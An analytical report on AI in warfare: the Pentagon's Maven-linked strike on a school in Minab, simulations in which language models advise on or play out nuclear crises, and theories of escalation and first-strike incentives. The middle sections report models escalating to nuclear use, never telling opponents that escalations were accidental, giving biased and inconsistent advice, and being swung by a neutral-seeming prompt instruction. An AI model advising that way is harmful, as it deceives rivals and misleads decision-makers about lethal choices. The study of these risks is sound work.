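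Central Command received the general's findings in April. The official said it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Meanwhile, according to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran might have used that information to avoid a similar mistake.

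The evidence strongly suggests that the United States struck the school, though Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and The New York Times notes that no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the attack with a US strike.

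In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes quotes the charge as "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Shalev quotes a passage about launching an indiscriminate attack. The first charge would be harder to sustain if US officers honestly believed that the building was military. A failure to distinguish the school from the base fits the second charge more easily.

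Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the US findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

### How the account of AI's role changed

In March, officials mostly blamed people and old data. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it doesn't show that Central Command's software was doing such checks.

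Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, attributed a larger role to AI. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

Both accounts can be true. The officials in March mainly explained where the wrong label came from, while Bloomberg's sources explained why it was not caught. Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on the second point, because its sources took part in the review and had six more months of evidence. But they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the review's findings. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven recommended the site and people approved it.

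It may be difficult to establish how much Maven influenced the people who approved the strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in a different strike. Bloomberg's sources could at least link Maven to the school in Minab, but a record of approval does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the strike.

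### How a check can disappear

An officer with too much confidence in Maven might trust its ranking of a naval base's importance, or might assume that it would raise an alert if a record was old or conflicted with other information. The assumption about alerts is more dangerous because it makes errors of omission more likely. Software can rank a site highly without checking how old the site's record is, unless the designers included that check.

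Each party could have a plausible reason to leave the check to somebody else. The software supplier could regard the data's accuracy as the military's responsibility. The intelligence agency could expect the command to verify an old record before using it, and the command could assume the agency would not have sent a bad one. A lawyer judging whether a naval facility is a lawful target depends on somebody else to establish that it is a naval facility.

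Suppose 96 of 1,000 target records are out of date, as in the earlier example, and three reviewers each catch 80 per cent of the bad records they see. If they work independently, less than one bad record gets through on average (96 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.8). If the second and third only confirm that the first has signed, about 19 get through. If all three check less carefully because they expect the others to catch mistakes, and each catches only 30 per cent, about 33 get through, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

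The same thing can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Maven adds a recommendation that can look like a fresh assessment even when it comes from an old record.

### Four possible causes

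Bad data is the best-supported cause. The New York Times, CNN, the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg report that US records or intelligence about the site were out of date. Military experts consulted by Albergotti said the building would have come off the target list if the database had listed it as a school. But the base next door would have stayed on the list, and missiles aimed at nearby buildings during school hours could still have hurt children. Planners would therefore also have needed to consider the timing of those strikes and the size of their warheads.

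The evidence that a missing software check contributed to the strike is more mixed. The analyst's tool was not connected to the target database, and a link might have been enough to stop the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite database warnings about old intelligence, so another warning might also have been ignored. A rule that blocked approval until somebody had checked a recent image would have been harder to ignore.

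A general warning is also easier to dismiss than a specific one. If hundreds of records carry the same notice about their age, a commander learns little from it about which building has become a school. An alert that showed the analyst's 2019 note beside the target would have been much more useful. Larry Lewis, the former US adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

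There is good evidence that the site was reviewed too little, though public information does not show exactly who skipped which steps. The civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and nobody updated its record despite several reviews. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

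If comparing old and new images took 20 minutes per site, 42 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift, or about 333 hours of work in total. They would have needed recent images and a way to enter their findings in the target database. One person who compared the images of the school and had the authority to take it off the target list could have prevented this strike.

The fast pace of targeting helps explain why nobody did this. CNN's sources described a rush for targets, and Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, said in an article carried by MyJoyOnline that an emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification". But the United States had chosen when to start the war, and the building couldn't move. Commanders could have delayed strikes on sites with old records for a day or two while analysts checked them, although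 people and equipment at genuine military sites might have left in the meantime.

The pace of the campaign doesn't explain why the record had stayed wrong for years. A slower campaign with the same records and reviewers might have hit the school a week later. Pace mattered most in the last few days before the war, when commanders reportedly saw that the intelligence was old and still had the option to wait.

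### Relevance to a crisis before war

The Minab strike took place after leaders had decided on war, so it provides no direct evidence about whether AI makes leaders more likely to choose war. Nobody had to judge within minutes whether an ambiguous movement was the start of an attack. The strike also cannot show how often Maven recommends the wrong building, because it is one disastrous error among more than 1,000 targets, and outsiders have not examined the others as closely.

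The case is more relevant to the military options that leaders consider in a crisis, which may depend on the same target records. Minab was an easy case in one respect, because the building was fixed and analysts had years to check it. They would have much less time to check a missile launcher leaving its garage.

A president considering a limited strike might receive a list of five buildings instead of 1,000. Reviewers could then give each building far more attention, which should make a mistake like the one in Minab less likely. But if a strike meant as a warning killed 120 children, the other government might find it very hard to avoid retaliating, and leaders on both sides would have to respond before anyone had worked out whose record was wrong.

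## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

A president weighing a limited strike would want a list of targets and a summary of what the other government seems to be thinking and might do next. A language model could draft that summary, much as one already sifts reports inside Maven. Almost all the public evidence on such advice comes from simulations, and in most of them no human receives the advice.

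### From forty reports to one page

A language model writes a summary one word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given its instructions and the documents, and then picks one. Most systems pick partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This process does not guarantee that every sentence is based on the documents.

Suppose 40 reports arrive about the launchers in the imagined crisis, of which 36 describe routine activity and four are alarming. A model told to list the most important developments will probably pick the four. Each may be accurate, but a leader who reads only those cannot tell that the other 36 described routine activity. Wording matters too, since "deployed to firing positions" sounds much more like preparation for an attack than "left their garages". An invented detail, such as similar movements at a second base, would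 be worse, because the leader might treat it as independent confirmation.

A model can try to infer an opponent's intentions by comparing the opponent's latest moves with its earlier behaviour and with general descriptions of states in the training texts. The model can then propose responses, though leaders may overlook any it leaves out. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to consider their opponents' perspective, or to slow the pace of events until tempers cool.

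### Payne's 21 games

The best-known test, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model received a profile of its own leader, an intelligence assessment of the opponent and the military balance. It also received a record of what the opponent had announced and done in the last five turns, with major deceptions kept for longer. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared nuclear first strike.

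On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions and saw a description of each, but not the number Payne used to score it. Eight actions were concessions, with scores as low as −95 for complete surrender. A return to pre-crisis positions scored 0. Eleven conventional steps scored from 3 to 100, and ten nuclear steps scored from 125 to 1,000, the score for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

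The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

| Highest level reached | Claude (share of games) | Gemini (share of games) | GPT-5.2 (share of games) |
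|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more: nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more: "tactical use" | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more: strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions at 725 and 950 on the escalation scale. In about 650 choices, no model made even a symbolic concession. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after nuclear-level actions. Accidents happened in 18 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

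The models' forecasts were probably worse than their accuracy rates suggest. Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the opponent's action, which Claude managed 66 per cent of the time and Gemini 51 per cent. But limited air strikes score 60 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that predicted limited air strikes would be counted as accurate even if the opponent started an all-out war, a distinction a leader would want an adviser to make.

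### What the 95 per cent counts

Reports differ on whether the study's 95 per cent refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use, because the paper gives that figure for both. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and 95 per cent of games reached 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure in its headline and the nuclear use figure in its text.

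The count of 20 games out of 21 with nuclear use may be too high, because the steps at 850 and 950 are threats, although they rank above actual strikes at 450. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side seems to have made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games and no nuclear weapon was used later in any of them, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games (81 per cent). With so few games, even a count of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 per cent to nearly 100.

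### The effect of a known last turn

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 played five open-ended games, four against rivals and one against itself. It also played eight games with a deadline, all against rivals.

Against rivals, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. It escalated to 450 in one of the open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If the deadline had no effect and the games were independent, a difference in escalation this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The difference in wins is weaker evidence, since one this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The opponents also differed, as Claude was the opponent in three of the four open-ended games but only three of the eight with a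 deadline.

The value of waiting changed as GPT-5.2 approached the deadline, which was set in turns, with no clock running. The model went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first, so its behavior is not evidence that it panicked under time pressure.

Suppose a leader values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and the use of a nuclear weapon at −0.3. The leader's side is behind, with many turns left. Conventional fighting gives it a 30 per cent chance of recovering, so restraint is worth 0.3. A nuclear strike would win only 40 per cent of the time, because the opponent can answer it, so it is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and restraint is better. On the last turn, conventional fighting can no longer close the gap, so restraint is worth 0. The opponent also has no later turn in which to answer a strike. If a strike now wins half the time, it is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and becomes the better choice.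 The leader's preferences haven't changed, and a week of reflection would not alter the answer. GPT-5.2's output on turn 15 of the mineral race followed much the same reasoning, and included the statement that "there is no future turn to recover".

Even the open-ended games had a known last turn. On turn 40 of one of them, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but then threatened to destroy cities instead. Knowing the last turn cannot explain all of the models' behavior, because half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early.

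The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully isolate the effect of time. In the first-strike scenario, both sides were told that hesitating meant annihilation. Another scenario warned of the regime's destruction and added that "all options must be considered". The mineral race is a fairer test of the deadline because defeat meant only economic and technological decline, and GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. Those rounds offer close to the right comparison for isolating the effect of time, but the paper gives no figures for them. The deadline probably mattered, but these games don't show how much.

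Real crises seldom have a known last turn, but an ultimatum can create a similar endpoint. An official who tells a model that Friday is the last chance to act may therefore get more aggressive proposals than one who describes the same facts without a deadline.

### The dispute over AI wargames

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames. Researchers run wargames to study human judgement under pressure, including how players argue with colleagues and which intelligence they ignore, whereas games between models provide data only on models. Panda and Reddie would rather have language models write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's responses, and analyse transcripts afterwards.

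Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely get into the training data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

They seem to have misread the study on one point, crediting Payne with the hypothesis that training on human feedback, in which people reward preferred answers, makes models escalate. Payne suggested nearly the opposite, that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games. An earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) supports Payne here. They had five models run invented countries through a 14-day crisis, and all five escalated to some degree. According to Stanford HAI, an institute that published a brief on the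 work, the most escalatory model was the only one without such training. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes.

In September, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, replied to Panda and Reddie. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) agree that games between models provide little evidence of how people would fight. They argue that such games are still worth studying because future decisions may come from people and AI working together. They also offer another explanation for the escalation, based on their own game about a border dispute. The models in that game avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side also had the explicit goal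 of settling the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference between the studies mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format separately.

Payne's scoring gives their explanation some support. Escalating further than the opponent won territory, and civilian deaths did not lower the score. Threats to destroy cities earned much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. They could respond to these incentives without being given the formula, because they received the results of every turn. But the rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under the same rules and neither side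 went beyond nuclear signalling.

Different instructions can also produce more limited wars. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by the researcher Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulations in which a model had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay found a similar threshold in exercises with people. The article gives no rates to compare with Payne's.

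### Models that recommend but do not decide

Two studies from August 2026 test models in a role closer to an adviser's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 76 expert-written scenarios of nuclear crises and conflicts. The five options ran from no escalation to nuclear use. All the models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

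The contrast with Payne's results arises partly because those results are counted per game, not per choice. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent). That is still well below the 17 to 20 games out of 21 in Payne's tournament, so the scenarios and scoring probably matter as well. The chance of receiving at least one recommendation for nuclear use would likewise grow for a leader who consulted a model repeatedly during a long crisis.

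Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. An officer who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model proposes one. If the model does so in a fifth of runs, an officer who asks five times will see the proposal at least once about two-thirds of the time.

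When scenarios differed only in the country named, recommendations averaged across models included a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ, but the models may also have relied on each country's reputation, as they seem to have done in Nemkova's forecasting tests.

The fixed menu also limited what the models could recommend. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine existing options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A staff officer who asks a model to pick from a list would not see those suggestions.

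*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise the only nuclear-armed side in a board game on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate, and varied only the language. When that side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Two further tests added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to reason in, with no new information about the conflict. Claude recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

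These rates are a poor guide to what a real adviser would recommend. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. Touchent needed the board-game setting because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in at least two-thirds of runs under every condition, so the language hardly affected their recommendations. The experiment is better evidence that a seemingly neutral instruction can completely change the recommendations of at least some models.

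### Comparisons with people

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. The closest comparison with experts is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, teams drawn from 107 national security experts advised the US president in a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan and recommended rules for the use of force. Language models posing as teams did the same task. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

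Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six more recent models the same briefings and menus as groups of US business students. The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, a very different tone from Payne's players. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. Low agreement doesn't mean the models chose worse, since the students were not experts and nobody knew the right answers.

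Models can also share human weaknesses. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) repeated experiments on hawkish biases, including the tendency to value a proposal less because an opponent made it. In five of six comparisons, changes in the set-up shifted groups of people and groups of simulated people in the same direction. A leader who consulted a model to correct such a bias might therefore get advice with the same bias.

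None of these experiments measured how a model's advice affects a person's decisions. Researchers have studied this mostly in everyday choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change how much they chose to give. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team tested 3,793 adults on four common biases, such as continuing with a failing plan because of money already spent on it. AI advice could reduce these biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the software presented the advice.

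*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Emery, which predates modern language models and found that computer assistance in wargames could make play more rational but also lead to more nuclear use.

A direct test would put comparable officials through the same simulated crisis, some with a model's advice and some without. If 10 per cent escalated without the advice and 20 per cent with it, researchers would need about 200 games in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even if each official played alone, the test would require about 400 officials, nearly four times the number of experts in the 2024 study.

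## How warnings and precautions can push two states towards war

A test of how one state's officials use a model's advice would still leave out the other state's officials, who watch what the first group does and respond. Two governments that both want peace can frighten each other through such responses, even if every report they receive is correct.

In the imagined crisis, the first state's software flags the fourteen launchers outside their garages. The leader fears losing the bombers on the ground and sends them to scattered airfields. The rival's satellites photograph the empty runways, and its software flags the change. The rival can't tell whether the first state expects an attack or is about to launch one, so it moves its launchers into a forest, where they are harder to hit. The first state's software now reports that missiles it detected an hour ago have disappeared.

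Neither leader has acted foolishly, since moving forces is a minor burden compared with losing them. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua points out that responding to events often requires less confidence than interpreting them. The rival, however, sees that the bombers have moved without knowing why.

The mistake comes from treating the rival's response as fresh evidence of its plans, not from the sensors, which worked perfectly throughout. Suppose the first leader puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent, and analysts treat each new move as three times as likely if the rival is preparing to attack. The estimate rises to 25 per cent after one move, 50 after two and 75 after three. But the rival moved its launchers into the forest after the bombers had left. If a frightened rival would hide them 90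 per cent of the time and one preparing to attack would do so 95 per cent of the time, that move should raise an estimate of 25 per cent only to about 26.

To make this correction, analysts need a record of what their own side did and when the rival could have seen it. A sharper image of the forest does not help with this. Software that compares a base only with the base's past behaviour lacks that record unless its designers add it.

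The loop can also stop, as it did during Able Archer 83, when a US general advised against answering the higher Soviet alert.

### Four readings of Joint Sword-2024A

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's president Lai Ching-te took office, China held the Joint Sword-2024A exercises around the island. Taiwan reported significant Chinese air and naval activity. Phua lists four explanations that remained plausible while governments considered their response: political signalling, a demonstration meant to coerce, a message meant to deter, and preparation for conflict.

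Ships and aircraft around an island fit all four. The timing suggests a political message, but an exercise can also provide cover for an attack. Less visible preparations would have been more informative than an exact count of the forces, as with Russia's build-up around Ukraine.

Phua says that AI did not cause this crisis, but the exercise shows the conditions in which governments will use AI warning systems. Governments had to work out what China wanted and consider how their own moves would look in Beijing. Phua gives examples of precautions that Beijing could have misread. Extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and talks among allies like the formation of a coalition.

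### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) tried to establish whether such fear could build up between two people who reason well. The version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first for fear that the other is about to shoot.

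Schelling's first result is that this fear does not necessarily grow. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, being surprised −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the known chance that the other side attacks through irrationality or accident. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as:

*P* < 1 − *h*

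If *h* is 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent. When each side's *P* is below the limit and both sides know this, neither has a reason to attack, and thinking about the other's fears does not give it one. If either side's *P* is above the limit, both attack.

When each side relies on an imperfect warning system, a leader who becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will respond to weaker evidence, and so is more likely to "retaliate" against a false alarm. This puts the rival in more danger of a mistaken attack, so it has a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

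Suppose a scare raises the first state's chance of attacking by mistake by one percentage point, and each state responds to any rise in the other's chance with a rise half as large. The first state's total increase is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 and so on, or about 1.33 points. In general, each point of initial increase leads to a total increase of 1/(1 − *ab*) points, where *a* and *b* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other. If *ab* reaches 1, the successive increases stop shrinking and the total keeps growing.

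Both states would be safer if they agreed to respond less readily, but neither can see what standard of evidence the other will apply in an emergency. Schelling suggests that a richer state might pay to improve its rival's warning system. By the same reasoning, AI that reduces false alarms can make both states safer, whichever owns it.

High alert also creates a deadline. Bombers cannot stay in the air indefinitely, and Schelling notes that an enemy could wait until the fuel ran out and the crews were tired. A leader who has put everything on alert may feel that the crisis must end, by agreement or by force, before the bombers have to land.

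### Jervis and the German ships

Schelling's players know the odds they face, but real leaders have to infer them from ambiguous evidence. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed 14 hypotheses about how leaders go wrong. He argues that people tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their theory.

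In 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway, yet the invasion surprised both. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' initial course was equally consistent with a breakout and an invasion. Jervis argues that the British and Norwegians should have been less confident in their interpretation, because the ships had not yet reached the point where the two routes diverged. A modern tracking system could have plotted the shared part of the route to within a few metres without showing which route the ships would take.

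Several of the other hypotheses closely fit the case of the bombers and launchers. Leaders tend to see other states as more hostile and better coordinated than they are. They assume that their own peaceful intentions are clear to others, and they attribute unwelcome moves to the other side's ambitions, overlooking their own part in provoking them. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. If a launcher crew left its garage early on its own initiative, the other state could make the same assumption, particularly if software displayed the movement as part of a larger pattern.

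Jervis illustrated these hypotheses with historical cases and psychological experiments, which do not show how often each error occurs. He also criticised writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear, because they offered little evidence that Soviet aims were defensive. Neville Chamberlain underestimated Hitler's hostility. Suspicion can be sensible even when it is usually wrong, if trusting an aggressor would do much more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

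Jervis later argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that states cooperate more easily when being exploited would do them little harm. In a security dilemma, measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Surveillance that can find a rival's nuclear weapons is a severe case.

### When a 40 per cent warning is enough

In an invented case, a state loses 100 units if its rival strikes first and nothing if there is peace. If the state strikes first, it loses 60 whether or not the rival intended to attack, because some of the rival's missiles survive to hit back. If its leader puts the chance of an attack at *q*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*q*. A leader who wants only to minimise the expected loss therefore strikes if *q* is above 60 per cent.

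The economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If a state loses nothing under peace, his formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) reduces to the state's loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first.

If better surveillance finds more of the rival's launchers, fewer would survive a first strike. The loss from striking first then falls to 30, and the threshold for striking falls to 30 per cent. A warning of a 40 per cent chance of attack would now lead the leader to strike, when previously the leader would have waited.

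The rival's threshold also falls, because a first strike would now destroy more of its forces. If this raises its loss from being struck first to 150, its threshold drops to 40 per cent, even though its own surveillance hasn't changed.

| | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state, before | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The state with better surveillance | 30 | 100 | 30% |
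| Its rival | 60 | 150 | 40% |

Ellsberg found the same effect in a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made a US first strike more damaging, but few would have survived a Soviet one, so both sides would have needed less evidence to prefer attacking. With weapons that are hard to destroy, such as missile submarines, the rival needs more evidence to prefer attacking because it gains so little by attacking them.

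The model omits a great deal:

- The leader has only two choices, when a real one could hide forces, telephone the rival or wait for another satellite pass.
- The probability of attack and both costs are known numbers, when in practice they are guesses. An adviser who says that surveillance has found nearly every launcher may be wrong.
- The leader's own precautions do not affect the rival's beliefs, which is the central problem in the loop.
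- Law, allies and the wrong of killing people to prevent a war that might never have happened do not count unless somebody includes them in the costs.

Ellsberg's framework shows that a more accurate sensor can make a leader more willing to attack, even when the other state is no more likely to attack than before. Ellsberg acknowledged that the framework was "in no sense a machine for providing answers", and it does not predict that any leader would start a nuclear war at 31 per cent.

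### Finding mobile missiles

How far the danger to an attacker of striking first could actually fall depends on how many nuclear weapons it could find. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to simultaneously prevent the victim from launching on warning and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers.

Destroying nearly all of an enemy's launchers is not enough. Suppose a state has 60 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 60 would be about 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰). Even at 99 per cent per launcher, at least one would survive 45 per cent of the time.

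Commercial satellites can photograph a place much more often and in much finer detail than they could in the late 1980s. At that time, two French satellites could do so once a day at a resolution of ten metres, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). The US company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can do so six times a day at half a metre, and Planet plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day.

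Thirty evenly spaced satellite visits a day would leave gaps of 48 minutes, in which a missile launcher driving at 54 kilometres an hour could travel 43 kilometres. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a published grant proposal, argues that pessimists have underestimated such gaps. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) also considers space-based radar, which works at night and through cloud, and concludes that crews can keep mobile missiles safe by making simple changes to how they operate. MacDonald thinks earlier studies assumed the crews would operate badly.

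The Cipher Brief gives a more worrying assessment, arguing that satellites that combine radar with ordinary images make hiding much harder. An older report, DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, described secret US military research into anticipating launches of nuclear-capable missiles and tracking mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

The war with Iran is a rough test, although the missiles were conventional. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in April 2026 that US intelligence thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact after five weeks of strikes. That figure may have included launchers Iran could not reach, such as buried ones. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* reported that Israeli officials, who excluded buried launchers, put the operational share at about 25 per cent. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported US assessments that Iran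 still fielded about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers.

These figures measure slightly different things, but even the lowest would be far too high for an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state. A nuclear attacker would have much more destructive weapons, but it would have to finish its attack in minutes, while US forces had weeks.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at base in peacetime and would disperse them on alert. Launchers are much easier to target in their garages, so a government that fears a surprise strike has good reason to send them out early in a crisis.

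A state can also fear for its missiles before any rival is able to track them. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese scholar Li Bin doubted that a proposed US space radar could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but still concluded that their survival in a nuclear attack was not guaranteed. Governments plan nuclear forces decades ahead and have to allow for sensors that do not yet exist. They may build more missiles, or prepare to launch before incoming warheads land. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that they can automate retaliation, as with the Soviet Dead Hand system. Preparing to launch early and automating retaliation would both make a false alarm more dangerous.

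### Submarines and shared satellites

Submarines are harder to find than launchers, and forecasts of when the oceans will become transparent enough to expose them differ by decades. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) concluded that this would probably happen by the 2050s, based on a model that its developers described as inherently subjective. Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples expects it by the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles which claim that an AI detection system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, replied that such a system would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on each submarine's signature.

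The best recent evidence suggests that missile submarines will remain hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improves detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains and considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. Submarines may even be getting harder to detect, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

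The risk also differs between countries. US missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean (Stefanick, 2025). China's lack direct access to deep water, according to DW, so Beijing has more reason to worry about the same sonar.

Schelling thought the United States had to look for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but should "simultaneously hope that the problem is insoluble". A rival confident that its submarines will survive does not need to fire early.

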